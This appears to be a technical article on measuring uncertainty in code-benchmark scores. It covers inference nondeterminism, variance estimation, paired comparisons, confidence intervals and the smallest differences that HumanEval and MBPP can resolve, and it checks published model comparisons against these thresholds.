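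He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 answers said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". He then replaced the relevant GPU programs with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were the same. The replacements were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the replacement.

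Batch size is only one source of the differences. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) also varied the hardware in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 in 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They ran each setup in both BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and the more precise 32-bit FP32.

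On the easy problems of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest questions, the standard deviation of the score across the 12 setups was between 0.8 and 2.3 points in BF16, depending on the model, and at most 0.4 points in FP32. The largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, came from a reasoning model on AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics test where each answer is worth 3.3 points. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, which gives small errors more chances to change a token. Yuan and colleagues also found that the two most likely tokens in these chains are often nearly tied.

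A model's outputs can vary across setups without its score changing much. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the ordinary models, the setups produced different outputs on 73% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems in BF16, but the standard deviation of its score was only 0.8 points.

Repeating a run on one machine can miss this variation. A tester who keeps the hardware and batches fixed may get the same score every time, while a colleague with twice as many GPUs may consistently get a different one. On a shared server, where the load changes, repeated runs differ. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that for agents that work through many steps, the standard deviation at temperature 0 can exceed 1.5 points even on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

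Engineers can make the output repeatable in several ways, but all have drawbacks. Full FP32 arithmetic doubles the memory and time that a model needs. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model's weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, adopted He's approach, but *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can slow a whole batch by 56%. It suggests that this is why people use the option mainly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches so that the standard GPU programs always add numbers in the same order, and processes 15% to 324% more text per second than He's method.

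Fixing the batch problem alone may not be enough. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) addresses differences that arise when engineers split a model across a different number of GPUs. *Vosti* (2026) adds that the scheduler and the cache of earlier calculations must also behave identically, because they determine the inputs to the GPU programs.

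Repeatable output makes a score reproducible, but not necessarily closer to pass@1. If a tester fixes the random seed and samples at temperature 0.8, each repeat gives the same score, even if the first run was lucky or unlucky.

### Estimating the spread

The results for each problem give a better measure of how much a system's score varies than the standard deviation of scores from several runs of the whole benchmark. If c of n samples pass on a problem, then n/(n − 1) × (c/n)(1 − c/n) is an unbiased estimate of p(1 − p). Adding these estimates over all N problems, taking the square root and dividing by N gives the standard deviation of a single-run score.

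Estimating variance from results on individual problems is much more precise than estimating it from total scores, even though both methods use the same programs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) simulated five runs of a 100-problem benchmark, with a success probability of 0.5 on every problem, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. Both methods gave the right variance on average, but the estimate from the five total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual problems.

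In that simulation, the true standard deviation of a run is 5 points. In 95% of experiments, the estimate from the five total scores would fall between 1.7 and 8.3 points, and the per-problem estimate would fall between 4.8 and 5.2. Five totals provide only four independent deviations from their mean, while the 100 problems provide four each, or 400 in total. This accounts for a factor of 100 in the per-problem method's advantage. The remaining factor of five arises because the variance of pass/fail results is unusually easy to estimate when p is near 0.5. The advantage is smaller for other values of p. If every success probability were 0.1, the overall factor would be about 33 instead of 500.

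Published work often estimates spread from only a few total scores. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend 32 web applications, reports standard deviations from three runs per model. On its scale from 0 to 1, Claude Fable 5 had the smallest standard deviation, 0.004, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 had about 0.025. *EvoWeb* warns that three runs give only coarse estimates. If scores are normally distributed, Fable 5's true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.003 to 0.031. With three runs each, the estimates for two equally variable models would differ at least sixfold about one time in 20, and a gap that large is more likely when one of the pair is chosen because it looked steadiest among several models. Fable 5 may well be steadier, but these runs are weak evidence for it.

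With two runs on the same N problems, the per-problem method needs only F, the number of problems that flipped between pass and fail. The estimated standard deviation of one run's score is √(F/2)/N. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of user feedback in web development, ran the coding model M2.7 at temperature 0 with and without a simulated user who steps in only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, yet 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) flipped. The formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.8 points for the overall score, because passes lost on some tasks largely cancel passes gained on others.

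### When the formula gives too small a spread

That cancellation depends on luck being independent from one problem to the next. If a random event affects many problems in the same run, their results rise or fall together, and the true spread is larger than the formula gives.

Suppose a server fault destroys a fifth of the variable system's answers, chosen at random, in one run out of ten. Its expected score is 60% in a normal run and 48% in a faulty one. The faults alone produce a standard deviation of 12 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 3.6 points. Variances add, so the total standard deviation, including ordinary variation, is 5.3 points, while the formula still gives 3.8. A larger benchmark would make the formula's error worse. With 1,640 problems, the ordinary variation shrinks to 1.2 points but the faults still contribute 3.6, for a total of 3.8.

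The random seed used in training has a similar effect. It determines, among other things, a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, and a lucky seed can improve the model on many problems at once. Wang points out that the per-problem formula works for the randomness in a model's answers but not for training seeds. When a paper claims that one training method is better than another, drawing more answers from one trained model per method measures those two models more precisely, but does not show how much each method's results vary between training runs.

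Some tasks in *WatchPoint* may have flipped together rather than independently. Its 980 tasks belong to 50 web projects. In one project, the first-attempt score fell from 30% to zero as seven tasks flipped, all from pass to fail. Seven independent flips would all go the same way one time in 64. In each of three other projects, five or six tasks flipped, again all in the same direction. These projects are among the most extreme of the 50, so chance may explain part of the pattern, but the pattern would also be expected if an early mistake in a project often spoils several of its tasks.

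Dependence between samples for the same problem causes a different error. When Ouyang and colleagues asked for five programs within one request at temperature 0, the programs were almost identical, but programs from separate requests differed. A tester who sampled only within one request would conclude that the system hardly varies. A server that returns stored answers would have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues note that stored answers or gradual changes in the service would violate their assumption that runs are independent, and that they could not check for either.

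Total scores are still useful because they include any luck that the problems share. If they vary much more than expected from the per-problem results, something probably affected whole runs. But a few runs will reveal only a large effect. With five runs and no shared luck, the standard deviation of the totals has about a 6% chance of being more than 1.5 times its true value, so a moderate excess is weak evidence of a shared effect. In the server example, there is also a 59% chance that none of the five runs contains a fault.

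## Uncertainty from sampled answers and from the choice of problems

A system's score changes when it answers the same problems again. It would also change if the benchmark used a different set of 164 problems of the same kind, but rerunning the system on the original problems can't show how large that change would be.

### Prediction noise and data noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats both kinds of luck together. He supposes that a benchmark's problems are a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool, which he calls a super-population, and asks how far the benchmark's score is likely to be from the average over that pool. The result on problem i has two parts: the success probability pᵢ, which depends on the problem drawn, and a deviation from pᵢ, which depends on whether this particular answer passed. By the law of total variance, the variances of the two parts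 add:

total variance = variance of pᵢ across problems + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Sida Wang calls the first term the data variance and the second the prediction variance. Dividing each variance by N, the number of problems, and taking the square root gives a standard error, which he calls data noise and prediction noise respectively. The same calculation on the sum of the two variances gives the total noise. Prediction noise is the same quantity as the standard deviation of a single-run score described in the previous section.

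For pass/fail results with one sample per problem, the prediction and data variances add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is pass@1, so a reader can calculate the total noise from a single published score. The steady system that always solves the same 102 HumanEval problems has no prediction noise, and the variable system that solves every problem 60% of the time has no data noise, but both have a total noise of 3.8 points.

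### What pairing cancels

When two systems A and B answer different problems, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of their variances. When they answer the same problems, a covariance term reduces it:

paired variance = total variance of A + total variance of B − 2 × covariance of the two systems' success probabilities

The covariance is positive if the two systems tend to do well on the same problems. A benchmark with unusually hard problems then lowers both scores and has less effect on their difference. Pairing can reduce only the data variance. For a given problem, A's sampled answers are independent of B's, so the two prediction variances add in full.

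If the systems have equal data variances, pairing reduces their combined data variance by a fraction equal to the correlation between their success probabilities. Miller works through an example with a correlation of 0.5, success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, and no prediction variance. Each data variance is 1/12, so pairing should halve the combined variance from 1/6 to 1/12. Miller mistakenly gives 1/9 and uses it to estimate that a benchmark needs 969 problems to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time. Using 1/12 reduces the estimate to 727 problems, which is still more than four times the size of HumanEval.

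With one sample per problem, a paired test of two systems needs only the problems on which they disagree. Wang shows that if A alone solves W_A problems and B alone solves W_B, the difference divided by its standard error is about (W_A − W_B)/√(W_A + W_B). Suppose the systems disagree on 41 HumanEval problems, of which A alone solves 27 and B alone solves 14. A then leads by 13 problems, or 7.9 percentage points, and the ratio is 13/√41, or 2.03. This is just above 1.96, the usual threshold for p < 0.05, so two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large less than 5% of the time.

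### Combining pairing with averaging

For two systems that score about 50% on HumanEval, Wang gives the difference needed for p < 0.05 under four protocols:

| | One sample per problem | Average of many samples per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

The threshold is 8 points with either pairing or averaging alone, but between 2 and 4 points with both. Averaging removes prediction noise, and pairing removes most of the data noise.

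Wang reproduces most of the table with a simple model in which success probabilities across problems follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the system's average. At p = 0.5 this distribution is U-shaped, and about 41% of problems have a success probability below 0.1 or above 0.9, compared with 20% under a uniform distribution. Its variance is p(1 − p)/2, half of the total variance p(1 − p), so data variance and prediction variance are equal.

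When both systems score 50%, each has a total variance of 0.25, so unpaired single runs give a threshold of 1.96 × √(0.5/164), or 10.8 points. Averaging removes the half of that variance that comes from prediction, which lowers the threshold to 7.7 points. If the two systems have the same success probability on every problem, pairing removes the other half. Pairing alone then also gives a threshold of 7.7 points, and combining it with averaging removes all the noise. In Wang's table, 2 to 4 points remain because real systems differ somewhat in which problems are hard for them. This corresponds to a paired data variance of roughly 0.02 to 0.07.

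Under the model, with one sample per problem, the paired variance is p(1 − p), the same as the total variance of a single system's score. The standard error of a paired difference is therefore about equal to the standard error of either score. For two systems near 90% on HumanEval, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a difference needs to be about 4.6 points, or two standard errors, to be significant. Wang recommends this approximation to experimenters who don't want to measure the noise themselves.

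### Why prediction noise usually dominates comparisons

Wang tested the model on millions of individual results, comparing every pair of language models whose scores were reasonably close. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, paired prediction noise was usually larger than paired data noise. He attributes this to current models learning from similar data by similar methods, so that models with similar scores also succeed on similar problems. Comparing them therefore cancels most of the data noise but not the randomness in their sampled answers.

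Wang's measurements on SWE-bench Verified are an extreme case. For one model, the total standard error is 2.2 points, and data noise alone would give 1.8. For the difference between two models, the total is 1.9 points, and data noise alone would give only 0.22. Data noise makes up about two thirds of the variance of a single score but only about 1% of the variance of a paired difference. Taken at face value, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.99 between the two models' success probabilities. The correlation may be lower for systems built in very different ways, and averaging repeated runs would then help less.

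The finding also does not hold at every temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short Python programs, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, but total noise was about the same at both. Except for answers with chain-of-thought reasoning, the Beta model still predicted total noise when data noise was larger, although Wang says this needs more data.

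Wang lists several other exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, language models that score near chance have more noise than the statistical model predicts. A guesser has the same chance of success on every question, so there are no shared differences in difficulty for pairing to cancel out. Two SWE-bench results from SWE-Fixer lie off the curve because it used a deterministic filter in place of a newly drawn answer. Models distilled from larger ones tend to have less extreme success probabilities than other models with the same score, and very weak models often have a single-peaked distribution instead of a U-shaped one. All of Wang's data come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may not extend to other kinds of scoring.

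### How many samples to draw

Miller and Wang write K for the number of samples per problem, which earlier sections called n. Averaging K samples divides the prediction variance by K and leaves the data variance alone:

standard error = √((data variance + prediction variance/K)/N)

The formula applies to one system's score or, with paired variances, to the difference between two systems that each draw K samples. The example here uses a data variance of 0.04, a prediction variance of 0.20 and HumanEval's 164 problems. These values are plausible as paired variances for two systems scoring near 60%, because the Beta model gives a total variance of 0.24 and 0.04 lies within the range implied by Wang's HumanEval table.

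| Samples per problem (K) | Programs per system | Standard error | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 3.8 points | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 328 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 820 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1,640 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 16,400 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

Ten samples per problem halve the standard error, but the next 90 reduce it by only 0.3 points. More samples cannot bring the standard error below √(0.04/164), or 1.6 points. Adding problems would reduce it further for the same computing as ten samples per problem, since 1,640 problems with one sample each would give a standard error of 1.2 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its users can only raise K, the number of samples per problem.

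Treating the 1,640 results from 164 problems as if they came from 1,640 different problems gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The correct figure is 1.9, because the ten answers to each problem share that problem's difficulty. Miller advises averaging the answers to each problem first and calculating the standard error from those averages.

Averaging over several samples per problem usually reduces uncertainty less for a single system's score than for a comparison between systems. For a system scoring 60%, the Beta model attributes 0.12 of the variance to sampled answers and 0.12 to the choice of problems. Taking ten samples per problem instead of one reduces the standard error from 3.8 to 2.8 points, and no number of samples can reduce it below 2.7.

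To use the formula, a tester has to estimate the two variances from samples. The variance of the per-problem averages overestimates the data variance because it also includes some prediction noise. For example, if two identical systems answer each problem five times, their averages will differ on many problems by luck. Subtracting the prediction variance divided by K corrects the estimate. Wang tried this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with five samples per problem. Without the correction, the estimate of paired data variance had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

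Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise unless the tester wants to study the model at the lower temperature. In his example, a model takes a true/false test with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns every probability above 0.5 into 1 and every other into 0. This raises the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the original temperature. The total variance is therefore unchanged, but averaging repeated answers to each question can no longer reduce it. If the probabilities instead run from 1/3 to 1, greedy decoding also changes the score, from 67% to 75%.

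### Does data noise matter on a fixed benchmark?

Data noise is the variation in score from drawing a different set of problems from a larger pool. One can reasonably object that no such draw took place for HumanEval, since everyone who runs it uses the same 164 problems.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), which studies how to replace a benchmark with a smaller subset, uses a long-standing method from survey statistics for fixed populations. It takes the scores on all N problems as given and treats only the choice of k problems as random. The standard error of the subset's score is then the standard deviation of the problem scores multiplied by √((N − k)/(k(N − 1))). For a greedy system that scores 60% on HumanEval, the standard error is 3.8 points for a random half of the problems and zero for the full benchmark, which leaves no problems out.

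Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, predicted how much more a score would vary if its problems came from fewer sources, such as software projects or question templates. The goal was to estimate the score on a fixed pool of problems, and leaving the finite-population correction out of the prediction caused errors of 13% to 35%.

The case for counting data noise is that few people care about these 164 functions for their own sake. Developers quote HumanEval scores as evidence that a system writes good Python, and a different system might have scored higher on 164 problems written by another team. The problems were not actually drawn at random, but treating them as a random sample gives a way to estimate how much a result depends on the particular problems. Wang accepts that data noise is irrelevant if only the fixed problems matter, but he wants it included when scores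 are used as evidence of general ability. He calls the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, incorrect because they cover only prediction noise.

If anything, the standard calculation understates the uncertainty about general ability, because it assumes that the problems are independent draws. Miller recommends a clustered standard error when problems come in groups. On the reading test DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. Qiu used templates that each generate many versions of one school mathematics question, and found that scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. Code tasks from the same project were much less alike than questions from the same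 template. For 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the standard deviation rose from 7.1 points when the tasks were chosen at random to 9.0 when they all came from two projects.

Even a clustered standard error covers only new problems of the same kind, so it does not show whether a system that writes short functions well can also maintain a large program. A claim about scores on HumanEval itself needs to account only for prediction noise, which is the variation between sampled answers. A claim about coding ability must also account for the choice of problems, and the total is still a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

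Leaving out data noise hardly affects a paired comparison when there are few samples per problem. In the illustrative case, it lowers the standard error from 3.8 to 3.5 points at K = 1, from 1.9 to 1.1 at K = 10, and from 1.6 to 0.3 at K = 100. A tester who draws 100 samples per problem could therefore find a 1-point difference highly significant on HumanEval but have almost no evidence that it would appear on similar problems.

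### Is the average the right thing to compare?

Averaging many samples gives a precise estimate of pass@1, but Wang describes cases in which a difference in pass@1 may not matter. For example, suppose system A answers every question correctly with probability 0.6 and system B with probability 0.9. If the tester can tell which answers are equivalent, a majority vote over enough samples brings both systems to 100% and removes B's advantage.

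In another example, system A has a 60% chance and system B a 61% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly. With enough samples, the tester can be sure that B is better. With majority voting over enough samples, both systems reach 100%. With one answer per question, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so the test can't reliably show which system is better. Wang links the single-answer standard to human exams and most scientific experiments, which don't allow averaging over repeated attempts.

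These cases matter most when a change makes a model's answers more consistent. Training can make a model more likely to give an answer it already preferred, which improves pass@1 without improving the result of a vote. Wang therefore recommends averaging for controlled experiments, such as those on model architecture or the training objective, but is more cautious when the aim is the best score on a particular benchmark. He also points out that any consistent difference, however small, becomes significant with enough samples. In the true/false example, about 184 samples per question would make the 1-point difference significant on those questions, though it might still be too small to matter.

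Raising a system's success probability from 60% to 90% is worth a great deal at any realistic number of votes, even though majority voting would bring both systems to 100% accuracy with unlimited votes. With five votes on a true/false question, the 90% system is right 99% of the time and the 60% system only 68% of the time. The weaker system needs about 100 votes to reach 98%.

The objection is also more about which system to test than about averaging. A model that answers once and the same model with a voting program around it are different systems, each with its own pass@1. If users will get the result of a vote, the tester should score that result. A single vote can still be wrong by chance, so repeating the whole procedure and averaging the scores would again reduce the noise.

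### Error bars on small benchmarks

The usual 95% confidence interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested how well this approximation works with 100 or fewer results. For each benchmark size, they drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 benchmarks per rate, and checked whether the interval calculated from each benchmark contained the true rate.

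With 100 problems, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller benchmarks and with CLT intervals for paired differences. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the CLT works when its assumptions hold, and they do not give an exact benchmark size at which it becomes safe. They argue that better methods are as easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks.

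One of these is the Wilson interval. The CLT method calculates the standard error from the observed score. The Wilson method instead considers each possible true rate, calculates the standard error for that rate, and keeps the rate if the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors of it. The results for HumanEval show where the choice matters:

| Problems solved out of 164 | CLT interval | Wilson interval |
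|---|---|---|
| 98 (59.8%) | 52.3% to 67.3% | 52.1% to 67.0% |
| 160 (97.6%) | 95.2% to 99.9% | 93.9% to 99.0% |
| 164 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 97.7% to 100% |

For scores near 60%, the two methods give almost the same interval. At the scores strong models now reach, the central limit theorem (CLT) interval is too narrow, and at 100% its width is zero.

Paired comparisons have a similar problem even in the middle of the range, because they depend only on the disagreements. The split of 27 to 14 gave p = 0.04 by the normal approximation, but an exact calculation that treats each of the 41 disagreements as a fair coin toss gives p = 0.06. By the exact calculation, A needs a split of at least 28 to 13 to be significantly ahead, which is a lead of 9.1 points instead of 7.9.

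Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals. A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each success rate is before the test, and updates it with the results. For a single score, they use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 164 passes out of 164, the lower limit is 97.8%, close to the Wilson figure. Critics object that the choice of prior is arbitrary, but in simulations where the uniform prior poorly matched the true rates, the Bayesian intervals generally still contained the true rate at least as often as the CLT intervals.

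Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, apply the same idea to each problem separately. If c of K samples pass, their estimate of the problem's success probability is m = (c + 1)/(K + 2), as if the tester had seen one extra pass and one extra failure. The estimated pass@1 is the average of m over the problems, and its uncertainty is

σ = (1/N) × √(sum of m(1 − m)/(K + 3))

They call the method Bayes@N, where N is the number of samples per problem. It ranks systems in the same order as the plain average, because it shrinks every average toward 50% by the same rule. It adds σ, which covers the randomness of the answers but not the choice of problems. Bowyer and colleagues model one result per problem with a single overall success rate, so their intervals for a single score cover both. Two Bayesian intervals for the same benchmark can therefore differ because only one of them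 includes uncertainty from the choice of problems.

In one simulation, Hariri and colleagues compared two systems with true averages of 60.8% and 62.13% on 30 questions. With 80 samples per question, the better system ranked higher 83.7% of the time. The difference reached 1.96 standard errors at about 285 samples per question. With 164 questions of the same kind, about 52 samples per question would be enough.

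They also gave real models four sets of contest mathematics problems and sampled 80 answers per question. On one set, HMMT'25, the order of 11 models settled after an average of 44 answers with Bayes@N and about 70 with the best version of pass@k. The reference order was the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 answers, which is a pass@1 ranking. An estimate of pass@1 should reach that ranking sooner than an estimate of something else, so the result is weaker evidence against pass@k than it appears.

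Under Hariri and colleagues' rule, one system wins only if the two systems' intervals do not overlap. This is stricter than testing the difference between the scores. With equal standard errors, two 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, while an unpaired test of the difference needs only 2.8. Hariri and colleagues test the difference in their own rankings with uncertainty.

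The uniform prior is a bigger problem here than for a single overall rate. After ten samples per problem, the steady system has ten passes on 102 HumanEval problems and none on the other 62, so m is 11/12 or 1/12. The estimated pass@1 is 60.2%, with a 95% interval from 59.0% to 61.3%, which excludes the true value of 62.2%. The two imaginary results move each estimate only slightly toward 50%, but averaging over 164 problems reduces the random errors without removing this bias. A prior that favored probabilities near 0 and 1, as the Beta model does at 50%, would shift the estimates less. The framework can also use results from an earlier version of the model as a prior. In simulations, this improved rankings when there were few new samples, but giving the old results too much weight made rankings worse as new samples accumulated.

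## The smallest differences that HumanEval and MBPP can resolve

With one answer per problem, each of HumanEval's 164 problems is worth 0.61 percentage points. Papers usually score MBPP on either its 500 test tasks or the 378 tasks in EvalPlus's current version, so one task is worth 0.20 or 0.26 points. A two-point lead on HumanEval is about three problems. Whether that lead is more than luck depends on how many other problems only one of the two systems solves.

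### The sign test and its floor

The sign test, which Dixon and Mood described in 1946, compares two systems on the same problems. Statisticians also call it McNemar's test when the results are pass or fail. It is the exact calculation from the previous section. It counts only the problems that one system solves and the other fails, and treats each one as a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance that the same number of tosses would split at least as unevenly as the results did.

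Suppose the systems disagree on five problems and A solves all five. The chance of five fair coin tosses all landing the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With six problems the chance is 0.031. So a significant difference requires at least six disagreements, and if there are exactly six, one system must solve them all. The smallest HumanEval gap that can be significant is therefore 6/164, or 3.7 points. The minimum is 1.6 points on 378 MBPP tasks and 1.2 points on 500.

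The floor applies only when the weaker system never beats the stronger one. If it wins a few problems of its own, the stronger system needs a larger lead:

| Disagreements | Narrowest significant split | Lead on HumanEval (164) | On MBPP (378) | On MBPP (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.7 points | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
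| 40 | 27 to 13 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 60 | 39 to 21 | 11.0 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

The bootstrap draws new sets of problems from the existing ones, with repeats, and checks how often the order of the systems reverses. Wang shows that it gives about the same answer as the sign test when there are many disagreements. Both then reduce to the ratio in the previous section, the lead divided by the square root of the number of disagreements. With few disagreements, that ratio overstates the significance of the lead. A split of 4 to 0 gives 4/√4 = 2.0, just above the threshold of 1.96, but the exact p-value is 0.125.

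Systems that score near the top of the scale disagree on few problems. Suppose one system solves 156 HumanEval problems (95.1%) and fails eight, while another solves 161 (98.2%) and fails three. The p-value is lowest, at 0.0625, if the second system's three failures are all among the first system's eight, so that the disagreements split 5 to 0. If the failures don't overlap at all, the disagreements split 8 to 3 and the p-value is 0.23. The 3.0-point gap is not significant in either case. Even a perfect score is significantly better only than scores of 158 problems (96.3%) or fewer.

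All of these figures assume one answer per problem. As the previous section showed, averaging many samples can resolve smaller differences.

### What real pairs of models need

*Eval-Arena*, a project that Sida Wang, Alex Gu and ten colleagues released in 2024, applied the sign test to thousands of pairs of models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it lists the smallest gap that was significant at p < 0.05 for any pair and the largest gap that was not. The last column of the table measures how well the benchmark separates a model from one twice its size.

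| Benchmark | Floor | Smallest significant gap | Largest non-significant gap | Signal-to-noise ratio for doubling model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 3.7 points | 4.9 points | 9.8 points | 1.12 |
| HumanEval+ | 3.7 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 0.50 |
| MBPP (378 tasks) | 1.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 1.98 |
| MBPP+ (378 tasks) | 1.6 | 4.2 | 5.6 | 1.66 |

Among these pairs, HumanEval gaps below 4.9 points were never significant, gaps above 9.8 points always were, and gaps in between were significant for only some pairs. Each threshold comes from the most extreme of thousands of pairs, so a typical pair needs a gap somewhere between the two to reach significance.

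Real pairs of models need a lead larger than the floor because the better model almost always fails some problems that the worse one solves. The project's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces in its *Eval Arena* entry, reports more than about 20 disagreements for any two models of similar accuracy. With 20 disagreements, a HumanEval lead has to reach 6.1 points to be significant. The pair behind the 4.9-point figure must have disagreed on 12 problems or fewer, because a lead of eight problems is not significant with more disagreements. A lead of 9.8 points can miss significance only if the models disagree on about 60 problems, more than a third of the benchmark.

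The Beta model of success probabilities from the previous section predicts that two systems with the same pass@1, p, will disagree on average on a fraction p(1 − p) of the problems. On HumanEval that is about 41 disagreements when pass@1 is 50%, 15 at 90% and five at 97%. With 15 disagreements, the narrowest significant split is 12 to 3, a lead of 5.5 points. With five, no split is significant. The required lead therefore shrinks as scores rise, until the systems disagree on too few problems for any lead to be significant.

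The number of disagreements is fairly predictable, so a reader can judge most published gaps without the results on each problem. By the README's rule of thumb for HumanEval, a gap of 4 points is unlikely to reach even p < 0.20, while a gap of 10 points is significant at 0.05.

Signal-to-noise ratios relate these thresholds to model size. Sida Wang and his co-authors took pairs of models from the same series, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and divided the larger model's lead by the standard error of the difference. They scaled the result to one doubling of size and took the median. On HumanEval, doubling a model's size typically raised its score by 1.12 standard errors. If errors are roughly normal, a single comparison of two models one doubling apart would be significant only about 20% of the time, and the larger model would score lower about 13% of the time. The larger model would score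 lower about 31% of the time on HumanEval+, where the ratio was 0.50, and about 5% of the time on MBPP+.

Reversals of this kind occur on HumanEval+. The README lists three series in which a larger model scored below a smaller one: Claude 3, CodeGen2 and a series labeled only "code-". MBPP+ appeared to rank every series correctly, despite having lower-quality problems. The project's members inspected the ten most suspicious tasks in MBPP and MBPP+ and found that seven had a wrong reference answer, tests that contradicted the description, or a description that left out something essential.

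They conclude that the number of problems matters more than their quality. Noise falls with the square root of the number of problems, so going from 164 to 378 problems should raise the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.5. That would raise HumanEval from 1.12 to 1.70, most of the way to MBPP's 1.98. But it would raise HumanEval+ only from 0.50 to 0.76, less than half of MBPP+'s 1.66, so size can't be the whole explanation. The medians are also noisy estimates, so the low figure for HumanEval+ may be partly due to chance.

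### Published leads against these thresholds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives a 95% confidence interval for most of its scores. Before any training as an assistant, the 8-billion-parameter model (8B) scored 37.2% on HumanEval, ±7.4 points. Gemma 7B scored 32.3% and Mistral 7B scored 30.5%, so the 8B model led by eight and 11 problems. Whether leads of that size are statistically significant depends on which two models are compared. Both leads fall well short of the roughly 10 points that the report's own intervals would require for a difference between two models, as Wang points out. On MBPP, the 8B model beat Mistral 7B by 47.6% to 47.5%, which is less than one task out of 500. The gap can be a fraction of a task because Meta used the higher of its own measurement of a competitor and the published score.

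The 70B model's lead over Mixtral 8×22B on HumanEval, 58.5% to 45.1%, is large enough to be significant for any pair in *Eval-Arena*. On MBPP, Mixtral led by 71.2% to 66.2%. *Eval-Arena* has no threshold for 500 tasks, but under the Beta model it is roughly 4.4 points, so this difference is probably real too. Because the two differences are in opposite directions, neither result alone shows which model writes better code.

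In its comparison of the models trained as assistants, Meta describes Llama 3 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o as performing similarly, "with GPT-4o showing the strongest results." The scores support the claim of similar performance better than the claim that GPT-4o was strongest. GPT-4o and Claude each led on two of the four Python benchmarks. Claude was ahead by 1.8 points on HumanEval and GPT-4o by 3.7 points on HumanEval+. The HumanEval+ gap is six problems, so it would be significant only if Claude solved no problem that GPT-4o failed. On MBPP, GPT-4o led by 4.8 points, which is probably significant, but on the 378 tasks that EvalPlus selected from the same benchmark, Claude led by 2.7 points.

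*Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) reports that larger versions of its model beat smaller ones on almost every measure. HumanEval alone would be weak evidence for some of these improvements. Going from 7B to 13B raised the base model's score from 33.5% to 36.0%, a gain of four problems, which is below the smallest difference HumanEval can resolve. In the version trained to follow instructions, the 34B model solved two fewer problems than the 13B model, scoring 41.5% against 42.7%. Both steps show more clearly on MBPP, where the base model gained 5.6 points from 7B to 13B and the instruction-following version gained 7.6 points from 13B to 34B.

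The same paper illustrates a different risk, that of reading a small difference as proof that a change does no harm. Rozière and colleagues trained models with and without infilling, the ability to fill a gap in the middle of a file. On HumanEval pass@1, the 7B model with infilling was 0.4 points better and the 13B model about 0.7 points worse. Averaged over both benchmarks and several values of k, the 7B model lost 0.6 points and the 13B model 1.1. They call this a modest decline and may well be right, but a true loss of two points in pass@1 could easily have produced the same HumanEval results.

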